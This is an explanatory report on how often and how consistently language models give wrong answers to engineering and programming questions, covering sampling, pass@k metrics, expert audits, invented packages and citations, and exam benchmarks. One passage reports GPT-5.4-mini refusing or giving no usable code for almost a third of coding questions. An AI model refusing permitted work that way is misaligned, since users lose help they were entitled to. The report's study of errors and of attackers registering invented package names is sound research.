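# Wrong and inconsistent answers from language models in technical questions and engineering education

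## What the terms mean and how a model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and engineering students use them widely for coursework. A model can give a wrong answer in the same fluent, confident tone as a right one. It can also give different answers when asked the same question in the same words. Either fault can occur without the other, so measuring one gives little information about the other.

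### One token at a time

A model does not compose an answer as a whole. It works in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far: the question, any hidden instructions, and whatever part of the answer already exists. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text, and starts again with the slightly longer text. The formula is

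$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service program with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay the same in every row below. Only the temperature changes.

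| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

In ordinary use, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. At temperature 1, more than a third of draws pick something other than the most probable token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Setting the temperature to zero does roughly the same thing in practice, because the formula would divide by zero and software takes the most probable token instead.

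A single sampled token can decide a whole solution. Suppose a model is solving a beam problem, and the next token will settle whether the ends of the beam are treated as pinned, which is correct, or fixed. If "pinned" has a probability of 80%, sampling will choose "fixed" in about one run in five. Every later line then builds on that error, because the model predicts each new token from the text so far. Greedy decoding would choose "pinned" every time. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would give the wrong solution every time, while sampling would sometimes give the right one. Greedy decoding therefore makes answers repeatable but does not ensure that they are correct.

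Identical requests may still get different answers, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch many users' requests together can shift the scores slightly. Some services let a developer fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, but Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same response.

Users cannot control the temperature of several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever reasoning (text the model generates as working before its answer) is on, and GPT-6 Astra offers no way to turn reasoning off. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the model ignores custom temperatures, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's reasoning is always on and its text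 is hidden by default, so two runs may diverge at a point the user never sees. The advice to set the temperature to zero therefore applies to older or smaller models, and findings obtained at temperature zero do not automatically carry over to the newest ones.

### Two senses of hallucination

In its narrow sense, a hallucination is an invented or unsupported statement of fact. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, goes further and counts a statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, even if the statement is true. Other surveys classify errors by what the output conflicts with. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts, and a faithfulness error conflicts with the document or instructions the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field's classification schemes overlap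 and that researchers are still settling them.

Engineering educators use the word "hallucination" more loosely. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, describe hallucinations as "confident but incorrect outputs". *Evaluation of Generative AI Models to Support Student Critical Thinking* (2026), a paper on circuit analysis, also uses the word for both incorrect and fabricated information. In this wide sense, a wrong sign in a moment equation and a made-up textbook are both hallucinations. In the rest of this report, the word means a confident, plausible output that is wrong. Because this definition is so wide, two published "hallucination rates" may have almost nothing in common, if one counts fake references and the other counts wrong exam answers.

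It also groups together errors that probably have different causes. For example, a simply supported beam 4 m long with a 10 kN load in the middle has a maximum bending moment of 10 kN·m, which is the load times the length divided by four. A model might choose that formula but miscalculate. It might instead treat the ends as fixed, divide by eight, and get 5 kN·m with correct arithmetic. Or it might give the correct 10 kN·m but cite a design code clause that does not exist.

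Deutsch and Oca distinguish the first two in their summary of earlier trials on basic mechanics problems, where average errors exceeded 10% in some cases. Some mistakes were miscalculations, and others began as a wrong intermediate assumption that the model carried through the later steps. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) links false statements of fact to how a model captures, stores and expresses knowledge. An invented code clause fits that account, because the model may have no usable record of the right one. Code references follow such a regular pattern that some token is still probable at each step, and training that rewards guessing may also encourage the model to invent a clause. A wrong answer is not always a guess, however. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note that models can reproduce familiar human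 misconceptions. Such misconceptions are common in physics.

This division by cause rests more on plausibility than on measurement. It is still useful because the errors need different remedies. A calculator will catch the bad multiplication but confirm the incorrect 5 kN·m, and a reader can find the invented clause only by looking up the code.

### Accuracy and consistency

A run is one submission of a question to a model, with no memory of earlier submissions. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the verified answer. Consistency is how much the answers to one question agree across runs, whether or not they are correct. Multiple-choice questions make consistency easy to score, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, since each answer is a single letter. With free-form solutions, someone has to decide when two answers count as the same.

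A model can then answer a question correctly every time, incorrectly every time, or differently between runs. Deutsch and Oca saw all three when they gave 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of basic Newtonian ideas, to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They submitted each question 100 times as a screenshot, at temperature 1. The model was right in all 100 runs on eleven questions and in 98 runs on three more. It was never right on another three, and on two of those it chose the same wrong letter every time. On the remaining questions, its answers were split between two or more letters.

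The two questions with 100 identical wrong answers show stable errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in all or nearly all runs. A student may ask again to check, receive the same letter, and take the agreement as confirmation. Automatic checks that look for disagreement between runs also miss these errors, a weakness that Terven and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and they point out that this would never be accepted in aviation or nuclear engineering. They measure consistency by computing $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, where $p$ is the share of successful runs, and averaging over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the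 time scores 0. Because the measure is based only on success and failure, a model that produced a different wrong number on every run would be rated perfectly consistent.

### The same text, the same answer, the same score

"Reproducible" can refer to the wording of a response, the final answer in it, or a model's overall score on a test. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight common tasks, using settings that should have removed randomness. They reported separately how often the raw text matched between runs and how often the extracted answer matched. No model produced repeatable accuracy on every task, let alone identical text. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that accuracy in that study varied by up to 15% between runs.

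Identical text guarantees an identical final answer, but the same answer can also be worded differently, so comparing text can greatly overstate how often answers change. In the data-processing tasks of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), the text of repeated outputs differed about 1% to 7% of the time, while a model acting as judge found their meaning equivalent in more than 99% of cases. Rewording is harmless to a student as long as the numbers stay the same. Comparing total scores can hide changed answers, because two runs of an exam may both score 80% with different questions wrong.

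A study may also give different results when repeated later, whatever the temperature setting, because a company can change a model without changing its name. *PromptResponse* cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

### Right once, or right every time

Two measures distinguish occasional from dependable success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is right. It comes from evaluating computer code, where users can test programs and discard the ones that fail. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service tasks, is the chance that all k runs are right.

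Two imaginary models take a ten-question test several times. Model A always answers the same eight questions correctly and the other two wrongly. Model B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each run. Over three runs of the same question, B has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of being right every time and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of being wrong every time, so its probability of being right at least once is 0.992.

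| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Right in all three runs (pass^3) | 80% | 51.2% |
| Right at least once in three runs (pass@3) | 80% | 99.2% |

B's 80% is an average, and B scores exactly eight out of ten in only about 30% of runs. On the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, A scores 1 and B approaches 0.36 over many runs. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check the answers. Someone who can check each attempt, with an answer key or a test program, will do very well with B. A student who asks once and copies the result gains nothing from B's 99.2%. Asking three times and comparing the answers would expose many of B's errors but none of A's.

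In practice nobody knows the true chance for each question, so researchers estimate it from n runs of which c were right:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The second fraction is the number of ways to choose k runs that are all right, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With 16 right answers in 20 runs, there are 1,140 possible sets of three. Of these, 560 contain only right answers, so pass^3 is 49.1%. Only 4 contain no right answers, so pass@3 is 99.6%. The score for a test is the average over its questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies that the formulas assume earlier attempts do not affect later ones. Asking for a second answer in the same chat breaks this assumption, because the first answer is still in the text.

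Real models fall between Model A and Model B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. This is a steep drop in reliability, as the paper says, but if the model had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Instead, it succeeded every time on nearly half the tasks, as Model A does on its good questions. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was closer to Model B. It succeeded in 51.70% of single attempts, and completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.93% every time.

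In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash was right on all three attempts for 31.2% of the tasks in one category and on at least one attempt for 54.2%. In another category of 18 tasks, it was never right, so retrying did not help.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A recorded case, or an expert's audit of a batch of answers, shows in detail what a wrong answer looks like, but does not give an error rate for technical questions in general. Exams and benchmarks measure the error rate of one model on one set of questions. Error rates on standard engineering problems have fallen so sharply since 2023 that the date of a result matters as much as the name of the model. Problems with no solution test whether a model will point that out or produce a number anyway. Only repeated questioning can distinguish a Model A from a Model B. Measurements on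 the computers that run the models can explain why identical requests produce different answers. Theory can explain why training might favour a guess over "I don't know", but it cannot predict how often that happens in a statics course. Experiments with learners show whether people notice wrong answers and how it harms them when they do not. Tests of detection methods count the errors a method catches and the correct answers it wrongly flags.

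## Recorded cases and expert audits of technical answers

### Four recorded errors

In early 2026, two colleagues working with OpenAI's programming interface separately asked ChatGPT whether they could get more accurate answers by making the model do more reasoning. ChatGPT told one no, without qualification, and told the other yes, if they used the interface's Responses API. The second answer was right, since OpenAI lets developers set how much reasoning many of its models do. Had only the first colleague asked, the project would probably have gone without the setting. The comparison was not controlled, because the wording may have differed a little and each account may have had its own custom instructions and chat history, which the model also receives as input.

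Language models also invent names of software packages. Packages are ready-made code that programmers install from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the package name react-codeshift to 47 instruction files for AI agents, which someone had generated with a language model and put on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2025. At least two of the files contained commands to run react-codeshift to modernize old code. The package did not exist. Its name blends those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, either of which could have been correct, depending on the job. Eriksen, writing for the security company Aikido, found the error by scanning GitHub for commands that named unpublished packages, and registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could. By then 237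 repositories contained the command, nearly all of them direct copies. After an initial rush, the empty package still drew one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, though download counts cannot prove who downloaded it.

ChatGPT wrongly told users that Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into playable notation, could import guitar tablature typed in plain characters and play it. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing such tablature among the failed uploads in the company's error logs. Holovaty discovered the reason weeks later by trying ChatGPT. Holovaty told 404 Media, as quoted by PC Gamer, that five to ten of these images arrived every day for a month or two. The company then built the importer, so the same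 answer would now be correct. Answer keys for questions about software therefore need to be dated, as do the models being tested.

A misread question can be harder to spot than a missing package. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a question from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The file upload area on a web page was not working, and the question included the page's code. ChatGPT took the question to be about the act of uploading a file and gave advice on file paths, locating the file on the computer and browser security rules. The fault was in the page itself, and the accepted human answer was to add an identifier to the upload field. Much of ChatGPT's advice might have suited a different question, so the comparison with the human answer was needed to expose the mistake.

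In each case, something outside the answer revealed the error: a colleague's contrary answer, a scan for missing packages, a company's logs, or a human expert. A wrong bending moment in one student's homework usually leaves no such trace. People also write up ChatGPT's striking failures but rarely report its correct answers. The published cases lean towards software, where anyone can look up a package in seconds, whereas checking an invented clause in a building code may require buying the document. No one can calculate an error rate from such cases. Even Soundslice's daily count has no denominator, because the company could not see how many people had asked ChatGPT about tablature.

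### Programming questions in 2023

Audits count correct answers as well as wrong ones, so they can give an error rate. Kabir and colleagues, at Purdue University, drew 517 questions from Stack Overflow, with roughly equal numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. They balanced the sample between heavily, moderately and rarely viewed questions, and between questions from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They entered each question in a new chat with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials. Two of the researchers labelled trial batches independently and revised their definitions until they largely agreed, then divided up the rest. The labelling took about 216 hours.

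They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, by a strict standard that counted any answer with even one wrong statement. Among the faulty answers, 54% had conceptual errors, in which ChatGPT misunderstood the question, as with the upload area. Factual errors, such as claiming that a function can do something it cannot, appeared in 36%, faulty code in 28% and wrong terminology in 12%. Some answers had more than one kind of error. The faulty code nearly always looked right, since only 2% of code errors were syntax errors. Logic errors made up 48%, and 39% involved the wrong use of a library or function, including some that did not exist. One generated loop would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10, which is impossible.

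ChatGPT made errors on 45% of the most-viewed questions and 58% of the least-viewed, and on 47% of the older questions and 58% of the newer ones. Kabir and colleagues attribute these differences to how much the training data contained on each topic. The overall error rate of 52% also depends on the mix of questions, and would probably have been lower in a sample that reflected what programmers most often look up.

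Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, judged human and ChatGPT answers side by side. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. The participants had 20 minutes and could search the web and run the code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven said the thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed a lack of expertise, but there was no statistically significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing the errors.

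The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the pool were wrong, so a random pick among them would be wrong about 63% of the time. With only about twenty such choices, the difference between 77% and 63% could be chance, but there is no sign that participants favoured ChatGPT's correct answers over its incorrect ones.

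All these numbers describe a 2023 model. On the 185 programming tasks in *CodeAssay* (2026), seven later models produced code that passed hidden tests on 77.3% to 98.9% of tasks, and the older GPT-4o-mini scored lowest. The comparison is loose, because hidden tests run the code but don't assess the explanation around it, and a set task is harder to misunderstand than a stranger's description of a broken web page.

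### Questions from Delft faculty

Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, wrote to 900 faculty members at Delft University of Technology, of whom 198 supplied three questions each (594 in total). Each set contained one question that a Bachelor student should find easy, one at Master level and one open research question. ChatGPT, in versions from December 2022 to February 2023, answered each question once in a new chat. The faculty members then graded the answers to their own questions on nine criteria, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The criteria covered format and English; scientific qualities such as completeness, correctness and reasoning; and broader qualities such as critical attitude and the likely consequences of acting on the answer.

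For scientific correctness, a score of 3 meant "partly correct" and 4 meant "mostly correct". The averages were 3.76 for Bachelor questions, 3.35 for Master questions and 3.43 for research questions. Research questions may have scored slightly higher than Master questions because a general review of the literature is hard to mark as wrong when nobody yet knows the answer. Graders rated 37 answers, about 6% of the total, "completely incorrect". ChatGPT did not state in any of its 594 replies that it did not know the answer. Its English averaged 4.17.

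Much of the gap between 6% in the Delft study and 52% in the Purdue study probably comes from the grading, since both tested GPT-3.5 within months of each other. The Purdue study failed any answer with one wrong sentence, while the Delft study could still grade such an answer "mostly correct". Readers need the stricter Purdue count to judge whether an answer is safe to copy.

The graders considered the consequences of using an answer as well as its correctness. They identified an effect on safety for 18 answers, which averaged 2.39 on a scale where 2 meant possible harm and 3 meant no effect either way. One grader, commenting on health, objected that an answer left out the danger of radiation damage to humans. Such an omission can do harm even if every sentence in the answer is true.

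The graders knew that the answers came from ChatGPT, and each judged the replies to their own questions. The study had no student answers for comparison. It used only ChatGPT's first reply, so it could not measure consistency.

### A later audit

Life cycle assessment (LCA) calculates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. For *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), 17 practitioners reviewed answers from 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 22 short tasks that experts in the field had suggested. The reviewers did not know which model had produced each answer. They found inaccurate or misleading information in 37% of the 168 reviews. Rates for individual models ranged from 25% to 62.5%.

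The field, the questions and the graders all changed, so the drop from 52% to 37% over two years does not show that the models improved. The ranking of models is also weak, because each model had only about 15 reviews on average and few answers had a second reviewer. DeepSeek-R1, which came last, was at a disadvantage because the survey ran its reasoning straight into its answer, which confused people. The field also lacks agreed answers. Published estimates of bioenergy emissions, for example, range from −56 to 163 grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule, depending on the assumptions, so some of the 37% may reflect disagreements about method.

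### Invented packages

Researchers can count invented packages without asking an expert, because they can look up each name in the registry. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. About half the questions were real Stack Overflow questions, with rates of 2.3% and 3.1% in two subsets, compared with 4.8% and 5.4% on questions that a language model had written.

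The questions came from an earlier experiment by Spracklen and colleagues on models from 2023 and 2024, in which commercial models invented package names at an average rate of 5.2% and open models at 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the newer group, has closed the gap with commercial models. However, the best 2026 result is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier test. Invented package names have declined less than wrong answers to standard engineering problems, at least among models of this class. Churilov did not test the strongest models of late 2026, or agents that can search a registry before they answer.

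The models' ranking depends on whether invented packages are counted per package mentioned or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini invented 5.0% of the packages it mentioned, the highest rate of any model, but it had the lowest share of answers containing an invented package, 2.2%. It refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

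All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a programmer who checks one model's suggestion by asking another may get the same wrong name back. Four of these names begin with @ember/ and refer to real parts of Ember, a JavaScript framework, that come inside its main package and cannot be installed separately. Attackers can exploit invented names by registering them and adding malicious code. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, at least one of them with malware.

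Automatic counting introduces its own errors. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but about a fifth of the supposed inventions were counting errors. The most common error was counting a correct import statement as an invention. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, a program imports sklearn, but the package is called scikit-learn.

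Looking up package names can also miss errors. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the invented names it flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so Churilov's method would count them as real. Code that uses genuine packages can also be described wrongly. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tested 17 models on impossible coding requests, 43% of the hallucinations were programs that ran without errors but could not do what the accompanying text or names described.

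### Invented references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and searched three scholarly databases for each of the 69,557 citations they produced. A citation passed if its title, authors and year together matched a database record with a score of at least 80 out of 100. Structural engineering had the highest failure rate, 50.1%, compared with 26.6% for language processing and AI. Naser suggests that models were trained on less of the structural engineering literature because much of it is in subscription journals. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for founding works. When asked about the same topics without a request for references, the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers.

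These rates overstate how much the models invented. Of the citations that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a model with web search check 75 of these, it found 71 to be real works. Another 31% were garbled versions of real titles. Only 6.0% resembled no known publication at all. Lowering the pass mark to 65 cuts the overall failure rate by more than half:

| Model | Failed at a pass mark of 80 | Failed at a pass mark of 65 |
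|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models together | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The figure for structural engineering uses the stricter standard and would presumably also fall under a looser one. Readers can usually still find a paper when the citation has the wrong year or second author, but they can't find one that was invented. In the life cycle assessment audit, some models hallucinated up to 40% of their citations. Reviewers found no hallucinated citations from several other models, but those models gave too few citations to rule out a rate of up to about 10%.

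Experts often miss invented references. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), the company GPTZero found invented references that peer reviewers had not flagged in 50 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. It also found more than 100 in papers published at another conference, NeurIPS. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) studied how specialists judge answers to scholarly questions. Only one expert in ten set out to check the citations, while others came across wrong ones by chance. Donaldson and colleagues avoided this problem by having their reviewers draw a box around every citation and mark whether the work existed.

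## Engineering exams and benchmarks: how often answers are wrong

Exams and benchmarks, which are question sets compiled for testing models, come with answer keys, so researchers can count wrong answers without relying on each expert's opinion of a good reply. The error rate still depends heavily on the marking scheme.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

The Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam is usually the first step towards an engineering licence in the United States. Frenkel and Emara (2023), in *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering*, collected 100 practice questions for the mechanical engineering version, but had to drop 53 because ChatGPT could not yet take images. GPT-4 answered 36 of the remaining 47 correctly (76.6%), and GPT-3.5, the free version, answered 24 (51.1%). The dropped questions included every statics question and all but one on mechanics of materials, so the scores hardly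 cover the subjects that depend most on diagrams.

Marking only the final choice also misjudged some answers. On one question, GPT-3.5 calculated 2,646.75, found no such option and picked 1,320 as the closest. Another option was closer, but GPT-3.5 got the mark because 1,320 was the correct answer. In thermodynamics, GPT-4 lost marks on questions that needed the tables candidates receive in the real exam, and in most of these cases it replied that it needed more information.

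Arithmetic errors were common. On a question about heat radiation from a university course, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the same correct expression for the heat transfer coefficient, which comes to 16.7, but GPT-4 gave 10.2 and GPT-3.5 gave 1.36.

A calculator fixes that kind of mistake, but it would not have prevented most of the failures in a Stanford study from the same period. In *Examining the potential and pitfalls of ChatGPT in science and engineering problem-solving*, Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 40 homework problems from an engineering physics course, all set in real situations. GPT-4 solved 10 of the 16 problems that supplied all the data (62.5%) and 2 of the 24 that left some out (8.3%).

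The researchers sorted the 28 failures into three modes:

- In 14 cases GPT-4 built a wrong picture of the physical situation. One problem asked how much force each of the 950 piles under San Francisco's Millennium Tower must supply to stop the building sinking. GPT-4 left out the weight of the concrete slab and of the piles themselves.
- In eight cases it made a poor assumption about missing data. It gave a duck a density of 950 kg/m³, at which the bird would float with more than 90% of its body under water, when only a fifth should have been.
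- In six cases it miscalculated.

Miscalculation caused four of GPT-4's six failures on complete problems but only two of its 22 failures on incomplete ones. A calculator would therefore have helped most on the complete problems, where GPT-4 already did better. When told to work step by step, the model solved three of the 28 problems it had failed but failed one of the 12 it had solved. The researchers asked each problem only once with each prompt, so these changes may just be variation between runs.

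By late 2024 ChatGPT could run short programs to do its arithmetic, which made its errors in mechanics easier to see. In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4o multiply masses by accelerations 100 times. Its answers were off by 13.7% on average. Telling it to use Python removed every error, so the researchers kept that instruction for the rest of the study.

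They then described a 6 m beam with a roller support 2 m from the left end and a pinned support at the right end. A load of 20 kN per metre, 40 kN in total, acts on the 2 m that overhang the roller. This load would lift the right end, so the pin has to hold the beam down. The correct reactions are 50 kN upwards at the roller and 10 kN downwards at the pin. GPT-4o gave 10 kN and 30 kN, both upwards. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave 30 kN and 10 kN, also upwards.

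Each wrong pair of reactions adds up to 40 kN, so a student who checked only the vertical forces would have missed the error. Taking moments about the roller reveals it, because an upward force at the pin turns the beam in the same direction as the load, and nothing balances them. GPT-4o still got the reactions wrong after seeing a worked example that differed from the question only in the size of the load.

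On truss problems, the models often calculated the right force but confused tension with compression. In one truss, a 600 kN load hangs from a joint with a single vertical member above it, so that member must be in tension. Both models said it was in compression after being given detailed instructions and several worked examples. o1-preview had first answered tension without this guidance, so the guidance may have misled it, although one changed answer could also be chance.

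Hope and colleagues also set the models a first-year statics exam on which 705 students had averaged 75%. Without help, neither model matched that average. A customized ChatGPT, with built-in instructions about signs and worked examples, scored 82%. On a second, similar exam, it scored 86% when the questions were typed and 50% when they were images. For the second exam, it could also refer to the first exam and its marking scheme, so the 86% is a poor comparison with the score of a student working alone.

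### The Kaiserslautern exam, before and after

A group at the RPTU in Kaiserslautern, Germany, happened to test models shortly before and shortly after a large improvement. In late 2024, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (*Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, 2025) gave five models 22 problems written for the study. Thirteen were simple problems about a single change of state in an ideal gas. The other nine were closer to exam level, with several linked questions each. Experts marked three runs of every problem as they would a student's script, with half a point for each correct step.

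| Model | Simple problems | Advanced problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 75.9% | 40.7% |
| Le Chat (Mistral Large 2) | 72.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | no meaningful answers |

No model solved any advanced problem completely in all three runs. The standard deviations of the scores were roughly 20 to 25 percentage points, except for GPT-3.5's, which was higher. These figures seem to combine differences between problems and between runs, so they probably overstate how much a model varied on the same question.

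All five models made the same error on one of the simple problems in all three runs. The problem described an adiabatic process, meaning one without heat exchange, but did not call it reversible, meaning free of friction and other losses. The usual textbook formula applies only if the process is both, and the models assumed reversibility. The group then tried o1-preview, which was the first model to solve the problem, but only in one of three runs. It scored 0.5, 4.5 and 3 points out of 4.5.

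GPT-4 lost very few points for arithmetic in this test. It lost 306 half-points on the advanced problems, including 201 for losing track of the situation described, 63 for wrong assumptions and five for numerical errors.

In April 2025 the group gave OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released days earlier, the same exam that 90 of their students had just taken, including the diagrams. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of the students failed and one earned an A. The model scored over 90%, higher than every student, and its three runs hardly differed. The group placed its result among the best in more than 10,000 similar exams since 1985. The model lost marks for small faults in its graphs and made one major mistake, about the thermal properties of a fluid of constant density.

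The two tests used different questions, but the exam was harder, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. The exam was also new, so o3 is very unlikely to have been trained on its solutions. The marks do not directly measure how many answers were correct, because most were for analysing the problem and setting up equations, and a student could in principle earn an A without calculating any numbers.

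### Two thermodynamics benchmarks

The same model, o3, scored only 82% on UTQA, a set of 50 multiple-choice questions that Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Canonical to Complex*. That was still the best result of any model they tested. Each question has four options, and the wrong ones reflect common student misconceptions. A sound approach that ends in the wrong choice earns no credit, which may explain part of the gap between o3's two results.

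Across 19 models, accuracy averaged 67% on the 33 text questions and 32% on the 17 that required reading a diagram. Guessing would give 25%. On the diagram questions, o3 scored 76%, while GPT-4.1 got only one right (6%). GPT-4.1 probably did worse than guessing because the misconceptions built into the wrong options led it to choose them. In separate checks, the models could usually identify the axes and the shape of a curve, but they had trouble connecting these to the physics, for example recognizing that the area under a pressure-volume curve represents work.

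Some text questions exposed the same weakness as the adiabatic problem at Kaiserslautern. If a piston compresses a gas of single atoms to half its volume slowly and without losses, the gas's absolute temperature rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. If the compression takes a millisecond, shock waves and friction heat the gas further, so 1.59 is only a lower limit. The strongest models increasingly accounted for this, but applying the formula for slow processes to fast ones remained among the most consistent errors. No model reached the 95% accuracy that Geißler and colleagues had set as the minimum for students to use a model as an unsupervised tutor.

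By March 2026 the leading models were close to that level on a broader test. *ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026) has 293 problems with numerical answers, made up of 110 lookups of fluid properties, 101 analyses of single components such as turbines and pumps, and 82 analyses of complete cycles, as in a power station or refrigerator. Düzkar computed the answer key with CoolProp, an open-source program for fluid properties, and standard formulas for air. Most values counted as correct if they were within 2% of the key. Six models attempted every problem three times without tools. The table gives the average score in per cent and the standard deviation across the three runs.

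| Model | Property lookups | Components | Full cycles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4 ± 0.9 | 92.1 ± 0.1 | 93.6 ± 0.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8 ± 0.8 | 90.8 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 0.1 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 1.2 | 87.5 ± 1.5 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5 ± 0.2 | 89.2 ± 2.5 | 81.0 ± 2.2 | 87.4 |
| Grok 4 | 91.8 ± 1.2 | 87.9 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 87.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.2 ± 0.6 | 76.2 ± 1.1 | 52.7 ± 1.5 | 73.0 |

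GPT-5.4's average score on the 82 full-cycle problems varied by only 0.1 points. Düzkar therefore describes the model as nearly deterministic on full cycles, but individual answers may have changed more than the average did.

High averages also hid weak areas. On component problems, the models scored 75% to 98% with water but only 44% to 63% with R-134a, a common refrigerant. Düzkar attributes the gap to refrigerant data being much scarcer than steam tables, which appear in countless textbooks and websites. That is plausible, but only ten component problems used R-134a, and the low scores also reflect other difficulties. Most of the ten were about compressors, the hardest component for every model. The problems also measured enthalpy, a fluid's energy content, from a different zero point than the one that may have been most common in the models' training data. Some models used the familiar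 zero point even though the question specified the other.

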